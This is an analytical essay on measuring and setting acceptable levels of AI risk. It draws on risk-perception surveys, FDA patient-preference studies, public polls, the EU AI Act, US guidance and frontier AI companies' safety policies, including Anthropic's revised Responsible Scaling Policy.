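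In November 2026, Burcu Esmer of the Wharton School and N. Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas proposed measuring AI's harms first, using a standardised tracking system with independent verification, in Knowledge at Wharton's *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*. This could settle some disputes about common harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, and would make it harder for companies to play down incidents or for their critics to exaggerate them.

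Such a system would also need to record losses from caution. If it counted harmful answers but not late releases or wrongly refused requests, regulators who relied on it would lean towards stricter limits, as drug officials did when Congress investigated only their approvals. For rare catastrophes, records of near misses could be more useful than counts of past harm. OpenAI probably learned more about the risk of losing control of its agents from the Hugging Face attack than it would have from years without an incident.

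## What risks people say they would accept, and for what

If the public is to choose how much risk to accept from AI, somebody has to find out how much risk people would take for a given benefit. Researchers have studied this for more than 50 years, mostly for older technologies, and regulators of medical devices have begun to use their findings. Pollsters often ask people about AI, but they rarely ask them to give anything up.

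### Watching what people do, and asking them

Starr's 1969 article in *Science* compared the hourly death rates of activities such as skiing, driving and flying with their benefits, measured by what people spent on them or earned from them. The risk people accepted seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would take about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They also seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from ones they couldn't easily avoid, such as electricity generation.

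These estimates come from a handful of activities and rough measures of benefit. Liu, Wang and Vincent point out in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that Starr's method also assumes that society has already found roughly the best balance between the risks and benefits of existing technologies. If people take a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative, their behaviour doesn't show that they find it acceptable.

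The method works even less well for AI. Millions of people use chatbots, which suggests that they accept the risk of a wrong answer. But their use doesn't show that they accept the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic, because one person quitting ChatGPT wouldn't make a pandemic less likely.

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles and nuclear power. They also asked how much safer each would have to be to become acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. The members thought most of the existing risks were too high, and they didn't see the riskier activities as more beneficial. But they said they would accept more risk from activities they thought more beneficial.

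Benefit only partly explained how much risk respondents would accept. They also rated nine features of each risk, such as whether people take it voluntarily and whether scientists understand it. How much people dreaded the risk and how unfamiliar it was accounted for most of the variation in these ratings, and both helped to predict how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. The 76 respondents were civic-minded Americans, a poor sample of the public, but when researchers repeated the study with a more diverse group almost 40 years later, the ranking of risks had hardly changed and dread had become more important.

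An AI catastrophe would probably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, so a risk limit based on public feeling would be stricter than one that counted every death equally, as in Jones's models. The stricter limit would probably save fewer people in total, but if people would rather avoid some kinds of death, a regulator who ignores that preference is not giving them what they want.

### Making people choose

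Respondents can call a risk too high without giving anything up. In a discrete-choice experiment, they instead choose between two hypothetical products, each better in one way and worse in another. For example, a patient might choose between a weight-loss device that removes 10% of body weight with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and one that removes 5% with no risk of death. From many such choices, researchers can work out the largest risk that people would accept for a given benefit.

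In a simple version, a device is worth

*V* = *a* × *w* − *b* × *r*

to a typical patient, where *w* is the percentage of body weight lost and *r* is the risk of death, counted in units of 1 in 10,000. Researchers commonly assume that the chance of the patient choosing device 1 over device 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(*V*₂ − *V*₁)).

They then look for the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the choices people made. A device is just worth having when *V* is zero, so the largest acceptable risk is

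*r* = *a* × *w* / *b*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 1. Both devices in the example are then worth 1, so patients split evenly between them. If the first device's risk doubles to 2 in 10,000, only 27% of patients still choose it. A 10% weight loss justifies a risk of up to 2 in 10,000.

Respondents don't have to name a probability, which most people find difficult, and they can't ask for a device that is both the safest and the most effective. But their answers are hypothetical and may depend on the method. *Patient Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatments*, the plan for a European study, proposes to test whether the method affects the answers by having similar patients complete a choice survey and a separate exercise in which they score the importance of each improvement.

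### The FDA's obesity survey

The FDA has used a survey of this kind to help decide whether to approve a device. *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho et al., 2015) surveyed 540 American adults with a body mass index of at least 30, the usual definition of obesity. Respondents chose between imaginary weight-loss devices that differed in effectiveness, risk of death, side effects and other features.

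According to Ho and colleagues' results, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for a weight loss of about 10% that lasted five years. More cautious patients would want more weight loss for the same risk. They turned the results into a tool that calculates the smallest acceptable weight loss for a device with given risks, or the largest acceptable risk of death for a given weight loss.

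In January 2015, the FDA approved the Maestro, an implant that sends electrical pulses to a nerve between the brain and the stomach. Treated patients in the trial lost 8.5% more of their excess weight than the control group, short of the trial's target of 10%. The FDA said it had considered the survey, which showed that a group of patients would accept the device's risks for the weight loss it was likely to bring. The agency also had other evidence, so it is hard to tell how much the survey affected the decision.

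So a regulator asked the people affected what they would accept, and then allowed a product that might otherwise have failed. This is still unusual. American regulators interviewed for *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies* named several decisions that considered patients' preferences, mainly about devices, while European regulators said companies rarely submit preference studies. More of these studies are under way in the United States. For *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*, Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues (2025) ran a choice survey on ways of attaching artificial legs, designed to inform the FDA.

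Patients who disliked the risk could refuse the implant, but an AI regulator would have to set one limit on catastrophic risk for everyone, however much risk each person would accept.

### How much safer a self-driving car has to be

Surveys about self-driving cars are more relevant to AI because, like AI, the cars endanger people who never chose to use them. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China. Each person considered either human-driven or self-driving cars, and said whether they would accept various levels of risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The study then compared the risk that a given share of people accepted from each kind of car, so nobody had to say how much safer a self-driving car should be.

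They concluded that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Liu, Wang and Vincent later repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a similar result. The following figures are yearly deaths per 100,000 people:

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths | 8.5 | 18.8 |
| Risk from human drivers that half of respondents accepted | 1.0 | 0.21 |
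| Risk from self-driving cars that half of respondents accepted | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The middle row shows why such answers should not be used directly as limits. Half of the Chinese respondents would accept human driving only if it were about 90 times safer than it was. A government that adopted their figure as a limit would have to ban cars, and most of the same people would presumably object. Liu and colleagues suggest that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they want the benefits of driving. The questions also covered only risk, so respondents did not have to choose between accepting the current danger and giving up driving.

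The comparison between the two kinds of car is more reliable than either figure alone, because both groups answered the same questions and probably exaggerated their caution in similar ways. A car that is four times as safe causes 75% fewer deaths. RAND's forecast suggests that waiting for cars that safe would usually lead to more deaths, but respondents weren't told this.

People may demand extra safety from self-driving cars partly because they don't believe the cars are as safe as they are told. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, 292 Chinese students imagined a taxi ride, half with a human driver and half in a self-driving car. The instructions described both as being as safe as human drivers are on average. Students still found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable, and lower trust in the car, rather than greater fear, explained the difference.

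Someone who doubts a safety figure will sensibly ask for a margin of safety. If an independent body confirmed the figure, the same person might accept a looser limit without becoming more willing to take risks. This matters for AI because few people trust its developers. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey in which only 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure AI is safe.

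### Safety against speed

Pollsters usually ask people which of two aims for AI matters more. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this means fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

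Unlike most polls, this one mentioned that caution slows development, but not how much slower it would be or what respondents would miss. Someone might accept a six-month delay to a better chatbot for the sake of safety, but not a ten-year delay to a cancer drug. A regulator can learn from the poll that most Americans want some safety rules, but not how strict those rules should be.

Other polls show a similar preference. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. More respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade (42%) than a positive one (17%). In Noetel's survey, 72% of Australians wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation.

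The options a survey offers can change the result a great deal. Minderoo (2025), a report on Australian attitudes, offered people three: strict rules that limit the risks "even if it slows down innovation", a balanced approach that protects people but still allows innovation, and minimal rules that leave most decisions to the market. In a later round, 36% chose strict rules and 53% chose the balanced approach. When people had only two options, 69% chose strict rules.

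About a third of Australians prefer strict rules only when they aren't offered a balanced option. That option is attractive partly because it promises both protection and innovation, and a regulator can't always provide both. When a safeguard blocks a useful system, someone has to choose between the safeguard and the system. The two-option question better measures what people would choose in that case, but it doesn't specify how much innovation they would lose.

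A middle option makes the same difference in polls that ask about risks and benefits overall. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) offered Australians two answers, and 64% said the risks to society outweigh the benefits, while 34% said the opposite. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) asked 1,000 Americans whether they agreed that "on balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks". Of these, 35% agreed, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. Americans may be less worried than Australians, but much of the gap could come from the extra option. In Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), another Australian poll, only 46% said the risks outweigh the benefits.

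The wording of a survey question can also favor one answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that two-thirds worried that advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. But most people would find it easy to expect harm from any technology that lacked proper safeguards. The result supports having safeguards, but doesn't show what people would give up for better ones.

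Opinions also change quickly. In Lowy's polls, the share of Australians who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans became more positive about AI for two years, then turned against it in 2026, especially young adults. A limit based on one year's poll could soon be out of date, but companies would find it hard to plan around a limit that changed with every poll.

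### Different people, different uses

AI experts expect more benefit from AI than the public does, but the two groups are about equally likely to worry that the government will regulate it too little. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, and it published the results in April 2025. 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Yet 56% of the experts and 58% of the public were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. This counts against the view that people support rules because they don't know about AI's benefits.

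Attitudes to AI differ widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans and 19% of Indians. Australia is among the more sceptical countries. According to ACS (2025), which reports on a global study of trust in AI, 30% of Australians believe the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, and 55% had experienced benefits from it, compared with 73% of people worldwide who had.

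These differences suggest, but don't prove, that Koreans would choose a looser limit than Americans. Koreans may be less worried because they see less risk, expect more benefit, or are more willing to take risks. Only the last is a difference in risk preference. If the first two explain the gap, it could narrow as people in both countries learn more, even if their risk preferences stay the same.

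People also tend to see less benefit in AI developments that they consider riskier. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked people to rate 71 possible developments, such as self-driving cars and criminal misuse of AI, and found a correlation of −0.52 between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Some developments, such as criminal misuse, really are all risk. But psychologists have also found that when people dislike a technology, they tend to judge its risks as higher and its benefits as lower, so asking them whether the benefits outweigh the risks mostly measures how much they like it.

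Views also depend on what the AI is for, which a single question about AI in general can't show. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans increasingly expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and in education, but are divided about health care. This fits the economic models, in which longer lives justify far more risk than cheaper goods do.

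### A one per cent risk

Noetel reports a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, which is the clearest attempt to ask the public what probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept. Half of them wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. If the other half would accept that risk, the median respondent's limit for those benefits is around 1%.

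A 1% risk is far lower than the economic models allow. Bostrom's simplest calculation allows a 33% risk of extinction for the 20 extra years alone. But 1% is also 1,000 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggest for a major biological or cyber disaster. The survey therefore gives some support to both sides of the argument about AI, because many people would refuse risks that the economic models allow, and many would accept a risk that some safety researchers would forbid.

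The same survey asked how safe AI should be, and 94% said at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death on a flight at 1 in 30 million, and a 1% risk is 300,000 times as large. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% of them wanted airline-level safety but didn't refuse the 1% gamble. They probably changed their standard when they heard what they would get in return, so the airline question is a weak guide to how much risk they would accept.

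Noetel's article argues for stronger regulation and bases its headline on the 94% figure. Noetel calculates from expert forecasts that the risk from AI is 4,000 times the airline standard. The answers about a 1% risk are a less dramatic but better argument for stronger regulation. The forecasters Noetel cites put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2–12%. If they are right, the risk is already higher than what half of Australians would accept for very large benefits.

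Australians also seem willing to wait. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. The ten-year delay lowers the risk by an average of 0.45 percentage points a year. By Bostrom's formula, using the actual death rate and assuming that a successful AI would prevent most deaths, waiting makes sense only if the risk falls by at least about 0.65 points a year, so the ten-year delay would not be justified.

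The two may disagree because many Australians don't expect AI to cure much, or because they care about what happens to their grandchildren. But as Noetel describes it, the question gave the length of the delay and the reduction in risk without mentioning the people who would die while waiting, who would include many of the respondents if the delay lasted 50 years. The survey could have measured the effect of this omission by first telling half the sample how many deaths an earlier AI might prevent, then comparing the two groups' answers.

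People also find small probabilities hard to use. Hammitt and Graham (1999) reviewed surveys that asked how much people would pay to reduce a risk of death. Someone should pay about ten times as much to avoid a risk ten times as large, as long as the sums are small compared with their income, but the amounts people stated usually rose by much less. A person who refuses a 1% risk of catastrophe might refuse a 0.1% or 0.01% risk just as firmly, so researchers have to ask about several probabilities to learn whether the refusal depends on the number.

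Many surveys can't record small probabilities. People surveyed for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used a slider to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two. The slider moved in steps of 1%, so someone who thought the chance was 1 in 10,000 had to choose between zero and a figure 100 times too high. It also started at zero, which may have lowered the answers. Risk limits in other industries are often far below 1%, and answers on a slider like this can't show whether the public wants a limit that low.

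### What people decide after hearing the evidence

One remedy is to give people time and information before asking them. In a citizens' jury, a small group chosen to resemble the public hears from experts and then votes. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in artificial intelligence decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two British juries of 18 people that each met for five days. The jurors chose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions.

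The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations when AI was used to diagnose strokes or match kidneys to patients. For hiring and criminal justice, they cared about explanations at least as much as accuracy. Explanations make it easier to find an AI's mistakes and biases, so the jurors in effect gave up a safeguard where they thought the benefit was greatest. This is good evidence that ordinary people can make such trade-offs for each use when somebody describes both sides. But the votes came from 36 people, and the choice didn't involve a risk of catastrophe.

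Hearing more about AI doesn't seem to turn people against it. In October 2023, Meta and researchers at Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Afterwards, participants generally had a somewhat more favourable view of AI's effects. A debate about biological weapons might not change views in the same way, since these participants discussed chatbots, and Meta, which sells AI products, helped organise the discussions.

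The views a regulator hears at a public meeting also depend on who attends. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a discussion at Harvard University whose audience chose to attend. Beforehand, the typical audience member put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control, at 40–60%. AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5%. A regulator that held open meetings would hear mostly from people like this audience or from companies, so a randomly chosen jury would be a better guide to what the public wants.

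### A choice survey for AI

None of these polls or juries estimates how much extra risk people would accept for a given amount of extra benefit, as the FDA's obesity survey did. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar method. Respondents chose between pairs of proposed AI rules that differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they were national or international. Researchers can use the answers to compare the appeal of safety with that of government control, but not to calculate an acceptable risk, because the proposals didn't include a probability of harm or an amount of benefit.

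A survey that did include them might offer this choice:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New cancer treatments arrive | 10 years sooner | 4 years sooner |
| Yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If people split evenly between these two, six more years of earlier treatment are worth an extra risk of 2 in 10,000 a year to them. With many more pairs, researchers could test whether people would accept as much risk for cheaper goods as for new medicines, and whether doubling the risk doubles the benefit they want in return. They could also tell some respondents that the developer had estimated the risk, and others that an independent auditor had. If the second group accepted more risk, the difference would measure distrust of the developer, and better auditing might allow a looser limit.

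Such a survey would work poorly for extinction risks. Many people would reject any policy that mentioned extinction, whatever the probability or the benefit, and the method can't calculate a limit for someone who never accepts a trade. It should work better for disasters that a country could survive, and for everyday safeguards such as filters that sometimes block legitimate questions. Ho and colleagues needed only 540 respondents, so a government could probably afford to run a similar survey before it set a limit.

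## How laws, standards and company policies weigh benefits

Governments and companies have written rules about acceptable AI risks without first running a choice survey of this kind. Most of these rules let whoever builds or uses the system decide how much risk to accept. They differ more in whether and when that person must consider the benefits.

### American guidance and agency rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, but does not prescribe a level. An organisation that follows it documents its own tolerance, the system's expected benefits, and the likely losses from errors, financial or otherwise. It then decides whether to go ahead.

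NIST's guidance considers benefits before the decision whether to go ahead with a system, as critics of strict limits would want. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive. Its firmest advice is to stop developing or using a system when the risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already happening or catastrophe is a risk. But it doesn't say how likely a catastrophe has to be for the risk to be unacceptable.

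Suppose two hospitals buy the same system for reading scans. One accepts a missed cancer in every 1,000 scans and the other in every 10,000. Both can follow NIST's framework, as long as they document their choice. NIST recommends collecting feedback from people outside the organisation, including on how the system might affect society, but each hospital decides what to do with that feedback. The framework can't by itself keep a useful system from patients, but it also doesn't give them control over the risk.

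Federal agencies have to follow stricter rules when they use AI. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment that includes the expected benefit. It must also seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate. If the agency can't meet the minimum requirements, it has to stop using the system.

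An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. For example, if a disaster agency wants to use AI to find earthquake survivors in satellite images, the officer could waive required tests that take three weeks, because the survivors would die before the tests were finished.

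The waiver in M-25-21 is one of the few AI rules that explicitly treat delay as a possible harm. It is easy to abuse because the officer who grants it is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, though the requirement to report each waiver to OMB is a partial check. The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced also told agencies not to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. Neither memorandum limits what a company may sell to the public.

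### Europe's test of acceptable risk

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must reduce the system's risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and overall. The Act sets no numerical limit, and that sentence doesn't say who judges. In practice it will usually be the provider, since most providers can certify their own systems. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* points out that the private bodies that write European technical standards will also have a lot of influence.

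In 2023, the European Commission's draft AI Act still required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible". The legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that year that this was unworkable because a provider can nearly always do something more. If it can't consider cost, it can't tell when it has done enough, so it stops at an arbitrary point without explaining why. They thought an open comparison of costs and benefits would burden companies less and deserve more trust, since outsiders could check the reasoning.

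Their evidence comes from medical devices, where European law used the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider costs when reducing risk, much as ALARP does. The 2012 European edition stated that manufacturers must reduce all risks as far as possible, regardless of economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices complained that nobody knew when a risk had been reduced enough. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document, so the trade-off remained but was harder to see.

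This evidence is suggestive but thin. It is mainly complaints and advice from people in the industry, who had an interest in a looser rule. Fraser and Bello y Villarino don't estimate how many devices were delayed or how many patients the stricter wording protected.

The current medical-device regulation also has a definition that the Commission left out of its AI proposal. It says that reducing risk as far as possible means doing so without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. To see what difference this makes, suppose that the mistakes of a system for reading scans kill 20 patients a year, and that the provider could add any of three safeguards:

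- An automatic second check costs €1 million a year and prevents ten deaths.
- A much larger set of training scans costs €500 million a year and prevents one death.
- A review of every scan by two more doctors prevents two deaths from the system's mistakes, but the delay kills five other patients.

| Safeguard | "As far as possible", read narrowly | With the medical-device definition | With a test of reasonableness |
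|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | required | required | required |
| Larger training set | required | required | not required |
| Review by two doctors | required | not required | not required |

The medical-device definition protects patients from a safeguard that harms their health, but it doesn't protect the provider from one that costs far too much. A test of reasonableness does both. Courts have long used one in negligence law. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* times the loss *L*:

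*B* < *P* × *L*.

A €100,000 test that removes a 1% chance of a €50 million loss avoids an expected loss of €500,000, so a reasonable provider would pay for it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, under which residual risk had to be "reasonably judged" acceptable. The final Act, adopted in 2024, is a compromise. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information. Providers must eliminate or reduce those risks through design "as far as technically feasible", which on its own seems almost as strict as the draft, because buying the €500 million training set is technically feasible. But the article also calls for an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the Act's requirements. A provider could cite "reasonably" or "appropriate balance" to argue that it needn't buy the training set,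 though courts haven't settled whether either argument would succeed.

The final wording is better than the draft but still doesn't require providers to compare residual risk with benefits. The legal scholar Martin Ebers later criticised the Act for this, arguing that a risk-based law also needs an analysis of benefits. An exception in Article 46 takes benefits into account more clearly. It lets national authorities allow a high-risk system onto the market before its checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. As with the American waiver, an official considers a particular system's benefits only when somebody asks for an exception.

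Fraser and Bello y Villarino also argue that judgements about acceptable risk depend on values, so regulators and the people affected should take part in them. Article 9 doesn't require a provider to consult the public on how much risk to accept.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2024–25 with comments from about 1,000 participants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

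Under the Code, the developer sets the limit in four steps:

1. It identifies the "systemic" risks of its model, which must include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
2. For each of these, it defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.
3. It explains how the tiers show whether the risk is acceptable.
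4. It tests the model, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

A safety margin can delay users' access to safe models. If a score of 60% on a hacking test would be unacceptable and the developer wants a margin of 15 percentage points, it has to stop or add safeguards once a model scores 45%. Some models that score between 45% and 60% will be safe, but they will still be held back. Without a margin, though, a model could pass the limit unnoticed because the developer underestimated it or because it improved after release.

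The Code's test compares the model with a level of risk and doesn't require a minimum benefit. A developer can consider benefits when it defines its risk tiers, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't have to publish what benefits it expected or how much extra risk it accepted in return. The Commission's AI Office receives the developer's framework and can challenge the limit in it, but the developer proposes that limit without public involvement.

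### What the companies' own policies say

The companies' policies consider benefits in different ways, and all four below depend in some way on what other developers do.

| Policy | Where benefits come in | How other developers matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks | They affect when it promises to delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards are meant to let people use new capabilities safely | It may relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them |
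| Google DeepMind, 2025 | It aims to balance security against innovation and access | Its adoption of safeguards may depend on whether others adopt them |
| Meta, 2025 | It considers benefits as well as risks when deciding on a release | It stops development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

OpenAI says it would relax its safeguards only after confirming that the danger had changed, announcing the adjustment, and checking that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would still stay more protective than the rival. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is "net new" and meets other criteria.

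These clauses all rely on marginal risk. Suppose five companies sell similar models that together create a 5% yearly chance of a disaster. If one company withdraws its model, criminals switch to another and the risk stays near 5%. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero, although the five together created the 5% risk. In the study, SaferAI researchers warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

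The clauses are sensible for one company acting alone, since its users could switch to a less careful rival, but they can't keep the total risk acceptable, which would take an agreement or a regulator.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took a different approach, publicly committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

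The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

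The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In some situations it still promises to delay. The April edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
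| Every rival with such a model can make a strong argument that it is safe | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay if necessary |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The list leaves out the situation that worried Anthropic, in which rivals have equally capable models and weak safeguards. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that situation, although it says it would strongly consider doing so. "Highly capable" also covers only models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research dramatically speeds up AI progress. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but meets neither condition doesn't trigger the promises to delay, though Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections on it.

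Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that the old policy read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. But the SaferAI study notes that the old policy already included an exception, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent ones. In February, Anthropic made this exception its main approach. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this doesn't commit it to pausing, so outsiders have nothing to hold it to.

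The new policy takes more account of benefits than the others do. Anthropic says it aims to make sure that its models' benefits to the world exceed their costs. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that estimates the risk left after its safeguards and explains whether and why the benefits justify that risk. This is close to the rule that would have allowed System A and blocked System B, since it compares each system's risk with its own benefits instead of applying one cap to both. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to quantify the risk or the benefits, so two people could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

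Which benefits count also matters. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk, the risk it adds to what rivals already create, to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high, it must analyse the benefits of continuing, including its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Those benefits are real if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. But a company will find it easy to believe that the world is better off with it in the lead, and outsiders can't easily test whether that is true. If Anthropic discounts its risk because rivals exist, it should also discount the benefits to its customers.

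Anthropic has some checks on this reasoning. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision, but when marginal risk plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic must seek outside review if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it made good decisions. The public can read the reports after the company has decided.

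Anthropic can also change its own thresholds, with the board's approval and after consulting the Trust. In April 2026, a model reached the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons if it significantly helped expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. By July, the model had to substitute for one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists, which made the threshold harder to reach, but the damage only had to be comparable to Covid-19's, which made it easier. Anthropic says the revision tracks the danger more closely, which may well be true, but the policy didn't require anyone outside the company to agree.

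In November, company plans still differed from recommendations for the industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can change the risk of disaster from AI, unlike the fixed odds of a dice roll, so people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. This is a good reason to spend more on safeguards before giving up any benefits. But some risk will remain after developers have done their best, and somebody still has to decide whether to accept it.

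### How the policies scored

In December 2025, SaferAI published a study that scored the policies of 12 companies, including these four. Its researchers rated each company from 0% (no mention) to 100% on 65 weighted criteria from the SaferAI framework, giving firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". The study covers Anthropic's 2025 policy, not the one that replaced it in February 2026.

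Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so every company could have raised its score by adopting commitments that others had already made.

Meta scored 22% for setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost every other company scored below 10%. Companies did better at describing the harms they want to prevent. Meta scored 75% for naming a catastrophic outcome in each area it covers, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

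These figures define how severe a harm has to be without setting an acceptable probability for it. OpenAI's definition would be the same whether the company accepted a 1% yearly chance of such harm or a chance of 1 in 100,000. No company in the study set a risk tolerance that combined probability and severity.

Companies scored even lower on consulting others about their risk tolerance. Every company except Google DeepMind got 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind got 10% for using outside research and information from industry forums, neither of which is public input. This weakens the defenders' reply, because none of these policies describes a way for society to choose the limit.

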